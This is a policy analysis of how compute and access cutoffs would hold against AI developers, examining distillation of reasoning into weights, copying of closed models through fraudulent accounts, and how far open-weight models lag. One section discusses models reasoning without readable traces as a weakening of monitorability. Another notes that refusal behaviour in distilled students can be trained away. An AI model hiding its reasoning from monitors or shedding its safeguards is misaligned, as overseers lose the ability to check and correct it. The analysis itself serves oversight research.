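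Much of the capability had nevertheless moved into the weights. An operator who lost all the compute for search would still have a network that had started with random moves and learned to play roughly like a human professional. But without search the program would no longer be superhuman, and it would be well behind the previous system. The plateau suggests that more training of the same kind would not have closed the gap, though a larger network might have narrowed it.

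### Chess with and without search

Later work on chess confirms that a program can play well without search, but that search still adds a great deal. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a DeepMind network with 270 million weights that learned from a chess engine's evaluations of positions and plays without search. The network was rated 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes as grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, which used a different rating scale, it scored 2,299. Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaGo Zero's successor, scored 2,292 there when it picked moves directly and 2,858 when it ran 400 search simulations per move.

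Two chess studies measured the same difference in other programs. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained a model on a limited budget and tested it with up to 100,000 searches per move. *CHSM8* (2026) tested ChessLFM, whose search takes about 30 times as long per move as its direct play.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Expected score of the version without search against the version with it |
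|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | about 5 in a million |
| Self-play chess model | 1,658 | 3,251 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | about 4% |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | about 14% |

The ratings come from different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. The amount of search the programs used also differs between rows, but training did not make search redundant for any of them.

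However, better training can sometimes outweigh the advantage a weaker program gets from search. In direct games, two models from *CHSM8* trained on records of chess games stayed 50 to 70 points ahead of ChessLFM even when only ChessLFM searched. If a government's cutoff left a rival with little serving-time compute, the rival could still catch up with last year's searching system by training a better network.

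Games are an unusually favourable setting for repeated distillation because the rules are fixed, the program can play itself millions of times, and the result of every game is certain. Ord thinks something similar might work for language models, but says that the gains could level off quickly, each round could take too long or need a much larger network, or developers could need years of engineering to make it work.

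### Fewer tokens or fewer weights

Distilling expensive reasoning into a cheap language model can mean producing either of two quite different student models. A direct-answer student answers without writing a long reasoning trace. A small reasoning student still writes the trace but has fewer weights than its teacher.

The compute for one request is roughly the number of weights times the number of tokens, by Ord's formula from the first section. Suppose a teacher has a trillion weights and writes 100,000 tokens per answer. A direct-answer student of the same size that writes 500 tokens needs 1/200 of the teacher's compute. A small reasoning student with 20 billion weights that still writes 100,000 tokens needs 1/50.

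After a further 90% cut in compute, the small reasoning student would have to stop at 10,000 tokens and would score lower on any task that needs more. The direct-answer student has no long trace to shorten, so its operator could answer fewer questions while keeping the quality of each answer the same.

The kind of student a developer gets depends largely on what y includes. If y contains the teacher's whole reasoning trace, the student learns to write long traces. If y contains only the final answer, the student has to learn to reach that answer within the calculations it does for each token, which is much harder.

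In January 2025, DeepSeek released some of the early small reasoning models, distilled from traces generated by its larger model R1. They are now obsolete, but researchers later used them to measure how much of a distilled model's output is still reasoning. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) made the smallest of them, with 1.5 billion weights, skip its reasoning on problems from a mathematics contest. It did the same with Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both models' outputs shrank by more than 70%, so most of the tokens they normally generated were still reasoning, even after distillation.

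The self-play chess model allows a more exact comparison, because its developers also trained a much smaller student and tested it with search. With 100,000 searches per move, the student was rated 2,873 and the teacher 3,251. Cutting the searches to 10,000 lowered the student's rating by 176 points and the teacher's by 137. Given the uncertainty in these ratings, the student depended on search about as much as the teacher did.

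A compute cutoff can still fail against a small reasoning student, because the student may need too little compute for anyone to control. A model with 1.5 billion weights runs on an ordinary laptop. The chess teacher's 100,000 searches took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Performance depends on serving-time compute in both cases, but no government could realistically take that compute away.

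### Attempts to remove the reasoning trace

Experiments that appear to produce direct-answer students need careful reading. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a method that uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher runs with reasoning mode on and the student with it off, and training brings the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's. In the original version of the method, the teacher also sees a correct solution.

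The main tests used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on problems from three mathematics contests. Before training, it averaged 63.1% with reasoning on and 19.3% with reasoning off. The table gives its scores after training, still with reasoning off.

| Training | Average score with reasoning off |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Teacher's reasoning mode on, correct solution shown | 33.1% |
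| Teacher's reasoning mode on, no solution shown | 44.6% |
| Teacher's reasoning mode off, no solution shown | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning off | 23.7% |

The student that rose from 19.3% to 44.6% had mostly gone back to reasoning at length in its ordinary answers, so the rise overstates how much reasoning moved into the weights. Across the Qwen3 models that learned from a reasoning teacher, answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times longer, approaching the length of the original reasoning. Up to 70% of the student's answers contained the marker that ends a reasoning trace, although its reasoning mode was off. An operator who ran the student on a tight compute budget would therefore lose much of the gain.

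Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, produced none of these stray markers. Its gain of 4.4 points is probably a better guide to how much the model's direct answers can improve with this amount of training. The experiment doesn't rule out larger gains from other methods, since the distillation didn't reward the student for being brief.

Developers can also try to shorten the trace without removing it. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) trained two models on reasoning traces compressed to various fractions of their original length. With one compression method, traces cut to half their length had these effects:

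| Model and test | Accuracy with original traces | Accuracy with half-length traces | Change in length of the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 67.1% | 68.1% | 16% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 53.1% | 49.8% | 19% shorter |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general questions | 35.4% | 38.2% | 19% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general questions | 33.6% | 41.0% | 27% shorter |

None of the students halved the length of its answers, so they copied only part of the compression. Cutting the traces further, to 35% of their length, made the Llama model's mathematics answers longer again. Shorter traces can evidently be as useful as long ones, and sometimes more useful. But a saving of about a fifth would make little difference in a cutoff that removed 90% or 99% of an operator's compute.

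Interactive tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, can't be distilled into direct answers, because some of the necessary information isn't available when the task begins. Distillation might reduce the number of useless attempts a model makes, but it can't supply the layout of an unfamiliar network.

### Losses outside the training tasks

A student that matches its teacher on the training tasks may have become worse at other tasks. Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a method in which the teacher is the same model as the student, but is given one of its own successful attempts at the problem and any error messages. This teacher takes more compute to run than the student because the model must first make enough attempts to find one that works. The method is therefore meant to put the benefit of repeated attempts into the weights.

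Earlier researchers had reported that this distillation method beat reinforcement learning on programming problems. Adhinarta and colleagues noticed that the earlier test used the same problems as the training, with only some of the checks held back. They split the problems into separate training and test sets and trained three models with each method. On new problems, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.6 to 4.9 points. Distillation lowered them by 0.5, 2.5 and 9.9 points, although it produced large gains on the training problems.

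The losses were larger when the test subject differed from the training subject. Distillation on chemistry raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its materials science score from 59.0% to 36.0% and its physics score from 59.2% to 46.6%. Distillation on any one of the four sciences lowered the average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points. Reinforcement learning on the same sciences produced similar scores on the training subjects overall and slightly raised scores on the others.

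Adhinarta and colleagues also checked whether each training step changed the weights in a useful direction. A small step improves a model on new problems only if it points at least partly in the direction that would most increase the model's reward on them. On the Qwen3 models, all 24 versions of the reasoning-mode distillation pointed partly the opposite way on mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that those students gained by adopting the teacher's writing style rather than by getting better at the underlying problems.

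Distillation from successful attempts also left the student with fewer distinct solutions to each training problem. That could matter after a cutoff, because a student that keeps writing nearly the same program gains little from trying again. The student might therefore perform well on its first attempt but make poor use of whatever compute remains.

These results cover only two published methods and small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Adhinarta and colleagues note that developers have successfully trained small models on the models' own attempts, using a stronger, separate model as the teacher, and have merged several specialist models into one this way. In their own tests, Olmo-3-7B gained 13.8 points in mathematics when the teacher was a separately trained reasoning model, and only 3.6 when it was a copy of Olmo-3-7B itself. A large developer with a better teacher and unpublished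 methods could probably do better. Even so, an operator preparing for a cutoff would need to know fairly precisely which tasks it wanted to preserve.

### Reasoning without written steps

Frontier models are getting better at answering hard questions with no written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this as a problem for oversight, since people who monitor AI systems often read their reasoning traces. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, finds that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The improvement in answering without written reasoning also affects revocability, because some tasks that used to require a long trace no longer do.

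According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

That is a much faster rise than an earlier study projected. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about three minutes. That task length had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, although the data are consistent with a doubling time of anywhere from about six months to two years. The paper projected 25 minutes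 by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's 40 minutes isn't directly comparable, because it applies only to mathematics and to unusually able students, but going from six minutes to 40 is nearly three doublings at once.

Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5 could directly answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed around 1,500 tokens. This is about the closest anyone has come to measuring how much written reasoning has moved into models' weights. But 1,500 tokens is a small amount compared with the millions or billions that AISI found models needed for hour-long and week-long tasks.

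The length of task that models can complete with written reasoning has grown faster, doubling about every 182 days on software tasks, compared with 373 days without it. If both trends continued, the advantage from written reasoning would double about once a year, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different kinds of task. It suggests that with each passing year, a cutoff could leave users with more capability but also take more away.

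### Distillation or better pre-training?

The evidence suggests that this improvement comes mainly from better pre-training and changes in model design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the network's design also helped. OpenAI linked training on model-generated data, which includes distillation, instead to how well models can control what appears in their reasoning traces. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a blog post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning improve together.

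Outsiders can't easily separate the two causes, because distillation can take place within pre-training. A developer can use a lot of compute to have a reasoning model write solutions, then train its next base model partly on them. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. If such data also makes a base model better at predicting text, a study of perplexity would attribute the improvement to pre-training, even though the reasoning came from the earlier reasoning model. A fair test would be to train two base models of the same design on the same amount of text, include a reasoning model's solutions in only one of the training sets, and compare the two models' direct answers.

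For a cutoff, it matters more that the ability is in the weights than whether it came from distillation or a better base model. But the source affects how soon an operator could obtain the ability. Someone who already runs a strong teacher model may be able to distil it in days or weeks, whereas a better base model needs another large training run, which is easier for outsiders to notice.

In some model designs, reasoning that is never written out can still use extra serving-time compute. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this hidden work, based on the longest chain of calculations a model can do without writing anything readable. A cap on reasoning tokens would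 not cover work done inside a loop, but slowing the chips would still affect it.

Looping probably adds little compute in most cases. A model that looped four times for each of ten tokens would use about as much compute as an ordinary model writing 40 tokens. An ordinary model that wrote a 1,500-token reasoning trace before the same ten-token answer would use nearly 40 times as much as the looped model. So even with loops, replacing a written trace with a direct answer greatly reduces the serving-time compute that a cutoff could take away.

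### Why developers distil without a crisis

Developers have a commercial reason to move reasoning into the weights whether or not they expect a cutoff. Suppose a distillation costs $2 million, including the teacher's attempts and the student's training, and lowers the cost of a task from $100 to $2. The number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

2,000,000 / (100 − 2) ≈ 20,400

A service that handles 1,000 such tasks a day would break even in about three weeks. After 100,000 tasks, it would have spent $2.2 million, compared with $10 million if it had used only the teacher.

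A weaker student makes distillation only slightly less attractive. If the student fails on 20% of tasks and the operator can detect the failures, it can send those tasks to the teacher. The average cost per task becomes $2 + 0.2 × $100 = $22, and the operator breaks even after about 25,600 tasks. If the student fails on half the tasks, the operator breaks even after about 41,700. Both numbers are modest for a popular service.

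The developer trained the student to save money, but it would also protect the service against a loss of compute. An operator that uses the teacher for 1,000 tasks a day at $100 each spends $100,000 a day. If cost is proportional to compute and a government removes 98% of the operator's supply, the remaining compute, worth $2,000 a day, is enough for 20 tasks with the teacher or all 1,000 with the student. If the student succeeded at only 80% of them, the operator would still complete 800, but it could no longer send the failures to the teacher.

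Developers often use the compute that distillation saves to attempt harder tasks, as AlphaGo Zero did when it used each improved network in a new search. Their most capable service therefore still needs a lot of inference compute, and a cutoff would still remove its newest capabilities. However, the distilled model they would fall back on improves with every round.

The commercial incentive is much weaker for rare tasks. An organisation that expects only 5,000 tasks would save $490,000 by distilling, but would still make a net loss of $1.51 million. It might go ahead anyway as insurance. If it put the chance of a cutoff at 10%, the student would have to prevent losses of more than about $15 million to be worth the extra cost. A company will seldom have that much at stake in 5,000 tasks, but a military or intelligence service might well.

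## Copying capability through a model's public interface

The basic method of distillation needs only a set of problems and the teacher's answers, so an outsider can use it without the weights, which stay with the developer. Anyone with an account can collect a closed model's answers and train a student model on them. If the developer later cuts off access, the outsider still has the saved answers and the student.

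### What outsiders can collect

An outsider usually gets poorer training data than the developer would. Providers often hide the reasoning trace, so the student model can't copy the steps. A public interface also doesn't normally return the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token, which on-policy distillation relies on.

Agents expose more to copying, because a closed model that edits files on a customer's computer has to send each command to that computer and read the result. The customer can record every command and result, even if the provider hides the reasoning in between. A long task may contain hundreds of these steps.

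Some uses of a closed model need continuing access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The company traced these requests to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A cutoff would stop this use, because the student model keeps producing new answers that need grades. But a student can train repeatedly on a teacher model's saved answers after losing access to the teacher. In a Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer says the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

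Copying can take few queries. Reuters describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers to make 10,750 examples in two languages, then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them.

A provider has no technical way to delete such files from someone else's computer. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, so they can close accounts or sue, but closing an account doesn't remove the data. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

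### What US companies and agencies allege

In its February report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It said it had traced each campaign to one of the companies with high confidence, using network addresses and other details attached to the requests.

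Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators dated June 10. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That campaign ended four days before Fable 5 came out. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes what the requests were for.

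| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What the requests concentrated on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and rewording answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering and agents |

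On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged in a joint advisory that these four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model released on July 16.

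Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list US models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model.

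In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). So a provider may need months to work out who has been collecting its outputs.

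These accusations are not fully independent of one another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have shared information about distillation since at least April, and all three gain commercially if governments act against Chinese rivals. Reuters' evidence is more independent because it comes from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show that distilling US models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An earlier Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline, found Chinese military researchers using answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train smaller, specialised systems. But published papers can't confirm the number of fraudulent accounts, and the studies Reuters describes in most detail used older models such as GPT-4o.

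### China's reply

US officials threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the charges were baseless and a double standard, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The ministry also said that many US companies have distilled Chinese models and that the technique is common throughout the industry.

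The ministry also points to the very short interval between the release of US frontier models and Chinese ones, apparently to argue that Chinese companies had too little time to copy. The short interval is some evidence against the idea that Kimi K3 is mainly a copy of Fable 5, but it is weaker evidence against distillation in general, because a developer can add a rival model's answers late in training.

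In private, Chinese officials were a little more accommodating. Reuters reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

Both sides accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models, and the US agencies call it a useful research technique. The two sides disagree about whether Chinese companies obtained the answers by deception, and how much those answers helped them.

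### How much distillation contributed

The accusers have published counts of accounts and exchanges, which don't measure how much weaker the accused companies' models would be without the data. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Neither side gave Reuters a figure for how much distillation had contributed.

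The volume of data doesn't show how much the collected answers improved the accused companies' models. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total about 58 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the ten trillion training tokens in Ord's example of a GPT-4-generation model. But developers use far less data in post-training than in pre-training, and a few billion well-chosen tokens could change a model a great deal during post-training. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers, but only the accused companies can do that.

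US officials have also suggested that distilled models look better than they are. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks. If he is right, distillation has narrowed the gap in capability less than the gap in benchmark scores.

The dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. On July 22, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and for 15 days between its return on July 1 and K3's release. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had at most 18 days to collect answers and very little time to train on them. The main training run for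 such a large model would normally have begun long before, so Moonshot probably used Fable 5's answers late in post-training. They could have improved K3's coding or tool use, but are unlikely to explain most of its capabilities.

### The Fable 5 datasets and Qwable-v1

The best public record of what people did with a few days of access to Fable 5 comes from hobbyists. One group, TeichAI, saved 953 sessions in which Fable 5 worked as a coding agent. Another, Glint Research, published a dataset of similar sessions. On June 15, three days after Anthropic withdrew the model, an independent developer who publishes as lordx64 released Qwable-v1, a student model trained on that dataset. *Qwable-v1* gives the training recipe.

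1. The starting point was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 35 billion weights, of which it uses about three billion for each token.
2. An earlier round of training had already taught this model to imitate reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.7.
3. lordx64 converted Glint Research's records into 4,659 examples, about 12.2 million tokens in all. In 81% of them, Fable 5's turn ended with a command to a tool, such as one that reads or edits a file.
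4. The student went through the examples twice, adjusting a small set of added weights. This took 14.1 hours on one rented Nvidia H200 chip and cost about $70.

A compressed version of Qwable-v1 runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so no cutoff aimed at data centres would affect it.

The student's learning was much less impressive. When prompted to act as a coding agent, it wrote its commands in the format used in the training examples, but it made up names for the tools, such as "read_file" where the original sessions had "Read". The examples were also narrow, mostly web and game development by one person. lordx64 published no benchmark results with the model and said the model's reasoning came from the Opus 4.7 stage, not from Fable 5.

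One critic called the project "XML cosplay", after the markup language the student model used for its commands, and said it showed the model imitating a format but gave no evidence of ability. In the discussion of *Qwable-v1*, lordx64 conceded most of the criticisms and promised to answer that one with test results.

The first results were poor. lordx64's description of the next version, *Qwable-v2*, reports that Qwable-v1 attempted 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. Of the 254 valid runs, only 109 (43%) produced any change to the code. The other 145 stopped partway through writing a command. lordx64 had not yet tested whether any of the 109 changes fixed the bug. There is also no score for the student before its Fable 5 training, so the result doesn't show whether that training helped.

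Qwable-v2 followed on June 27. It used 9,842 examples and cost about $390, including $200 for a failed first attempt. In three spot checks it did better at using the real tool names, but its benchmark scores were still pending at release.

Two other models with Fable in their names came with comparisons with the models they were built from. *fable coder 35B A3B* was tested on short programming problems, and lemuralabs' *Qwen3.6-27B-Fable-Agentic* was tested on general knowledge, school mathematics and hard science.

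| Model | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fable coder 35B A3B* | HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| *fable coder 35B A3B* | MBPP (programming) | 73.0% | 78.2% |
| lemuralabs | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.86% | 88.29% |
| lemuralabs | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.00% | 97.33% |
| lemuralabs | GPQA Diamond (science) | 57.58% | 57.07% |

The lemuralabs changes amount to five more correct answers on the first test, two fewer on the second and one fewer on the third, differences that could easily be due to chance. The gain of 5.2 points on MBPP may be real, but MBPP consists of simple exercises, and the developers ran the test themselves. None of these results suggests that hobbyists captured much of what made Fable 5 better than other models.

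Anthropic has little chance of recalling Claude Fable 5's answers, because it is unlikely to find every copy. People copied Glint Research's dataset of those answers so freely that its creators began asking for credit. *Glint Research*, a message from CompactAI to the owner of one copy, mentions several others and asks the owner to delete the file or name the source. The data has also been used to train other models. Aglawe's *Parable Qwen3 8B Claude Fable 5* describes a smaller model trained on the same records and advises users to treat the code it writes as a draft.

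### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic had hidden Fable 5's readable reasoning, which limited the hobbyists. lordx64 had planned to use two other collections of Fable 5 sessions but found no readable reasoning in either. Glint Research's dataset contained reasoning only because the group added it afterwards. It isn't clear how the group did this, but someone who adds reasoning to a finished session can already see what the model did next.

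In the mathematics experiment in the previous section, a student model did worse after training on reasoning from a model that already knew the answers. Coding sessions are quite different, so the loss there may be larger or smaller, but reasoning added later is probably less useful than the original.

Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop others from training on its actions. According to *Fable-5 SFT Combined (v2)*, 5,183 of the 9,842 examples lordx64 used to train Qwable-v2 contain no reasoning. A provider can't hide the commands that an agent sends to a customer's own computer without making the agent useless.

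Hiding a model's reasoning traces mainly hurts honest customers, who can't see how the model reached an answer or notice a mistake in its reasoning. Outside safety researchers also lose this evidence, though the developer can still read the traces.

### Detecting collection

Providers can look for accounts that appear to be gathering training data. The amount a distiller collects before being caught is roughly

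answers = accounts × requests per account per day × days

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba work out to an average of about 26 requests per account per day (28.8 million exchanges, divided by 25,000 accounts and 45 days). A busy programmer could send more, so a limit on each account would barely have slowed the campaign. Together the accounts made about 640,000 requests a day. Even if Anthropic had closed every account after one day, the operators would have had 137 times as many answers as lordx64 used for Qwable-v1.

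Detection can also flag honest customers. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 23,750 distillers and 99,750 honest customers. Closing every flagged account would shut out about four honest customers for each distiller. Providers can reduce these errors by looking for many accounts that behave alike, as Anthropic says it does.

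Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to the campaign. A US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through intermediaries after US developers tightened their controls, according to ASIS International. Anthropic has also strengthened identity checks for students, security researchers and startups.

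### Making answers harder to train on

The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for legitimate customers. Its report gives no measurements of how well these safeguards work.

This defence is likely to be weakest on the tasks where distillation works best. If a distiller asks for a program and has tests for it, a deliberately faulty program fails the tests and never reaches the training set. The agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Changes to only the style or explanation of a correct answer would be harder to filter out, but would probably harm the student less.

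Mistakes matter here as well, because the provider in the example above would give altered answers to 99,750 honest customers, who might never find out. An incorrect line in a medical summary or safety software could do more harm than closing the account. Customers who suspected this was happening would also have reason to trust the provider less.

### What a few days of access can transfer

A well-funded company could do far more in the same three days than the hobbyist who made Qwable-v1 with $70. At the rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's operators, it could collect about 1.9 million exchanges, some 400 times the number of examples used for Qwable-v1. A company could also start on the first day. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

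Such a company could acquire solutions to problems it had prepared, a strong coding agent's working methods, and better performance on a few chosen kinds of task. As earlier sections described, gains on the training tasks can come with worse performance on other tasks, and weak models can't always follow a strong model's steps. A company that already has a model close to the frontier would therefore benefit most.

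A few days of the teacher's answers can't give a student the teacher's full ability on unfamiliar problems, or replace the teacher's help with tasks that come up after the cutoff. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, and a student that reasons at length needs them every time it runs. SiliconANGLE describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model at its release, so running it for many users takes a lot of hardware. A compute cutoff could still restrict a student of that size, but not one that fits on a home computer.

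The provider's safeguards also limit what outsiders can copy, because a request blocked by a classifier produces no answer to save. The hacking abilities that worried US officials in June were therefore harder to collect from Fable 5 than its ordinary programming skills. The two overlap, though, since a student model that learns to find and fix bugs also learns something about finding flaws to exploit. The student also runs without the provider's classifiers. It may pick up some of the teacher's tendency to refuse requests, and lordx64 warns that Qwable-v1 might refuse requests the original Qwen model would accept. But anyone with the student's weights can try to train that tendency away.

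## How long a cutoff would hold

Stored outputs and distilled models reduce the effect of a cutoff from its first day. Over the following months, an actor can also find another supplier, move to chips the cutoff doesn't cover, or wait until the same work needs less compute. How soon the actor regains the lost capability depends largely on whether it was a customer of a closed model, holds stolen weights, or uses an open-weight model.

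### Customers, thieves and open-weight users

A customer of a closed model never had the weights, so an access cutoff ends all use of that model. Recovery could take only hours if another developer has an equally good model and will accept the customer. If every leading developer refuses, the customer has to use the best open-weight model until a better one is released.

Someone with stolen weights loses nothing when the developer closes accounts. If a compute cutoff stops their chips, they need to copy the weights to other chips and set up the software again. But they don't get the developer's later versions, and a thief who wants to stay hidden will find it hard to rent thousands of chips.

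Open-weight users start with a weaker model but can run it openly on any company's chips. The essay *The Chip, Not the Code* argues that volunteers in many countries could keep such a model running with no central point where it could be switched off, but that they couldn't train its successor without a huge, closely connected cluster. The research on slower connections described earlier weakens the second claim somewhat. But for now, open-weight users can keep the models they have and depend on large developers for better ones.

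### What weights are worth without many chips

Ord argues that high serving costs make stolen or open weights less useful. For example, suppose a developer spends 100 units of money on training a model and 900 on serving it over its lifetime. A thief who wants to offer the same service still has to spend the 900, so the theft saves only 10% of the total. If serving cost only 100, the theft would save half.

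The same numbers explain his exception for someone who needs only a few tasks done. A thief who wants a millionth of that service uses 0.0009 units for serving and avoids the 100 for training. Such a person may not need the best weights. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference compute, if the gains don't level off first.

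A large model needs some hardware even to do a few tasks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That many chips is too much for a home but within reach of a university or a mid-sized company. An operator that lost 99% of its 1,800 H100s could still run one copy of the model.

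### How far open-weight models lag

A customer cut off by every leading developer must wait for open-weight models to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), from January to late May 2026. The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as caught up once the remaining difference could be chance. If it has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap has widened slightly.

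A customer who lost a brand-new model could wait longer for an open-weight match than these averages suggest. Epoch starts counting when a better closed model overtakes the matched one, but the customer's wait could start as early as launch day. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, just above the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out more than eight months earlier.

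Other tests mostly give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. AISI found the same model about five months behind on short hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from the autumn.

| Tester and date (2026) | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | General index of many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
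| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall capability | about 8 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range is narrower than the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. But AISI warns that open-weight developers may not match the more recent jumps in hacking ability as quickly. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

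Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Customers never had access to the unreleased models, so the second reason matters little for them, but it could matter a great deal if someone stole those models.

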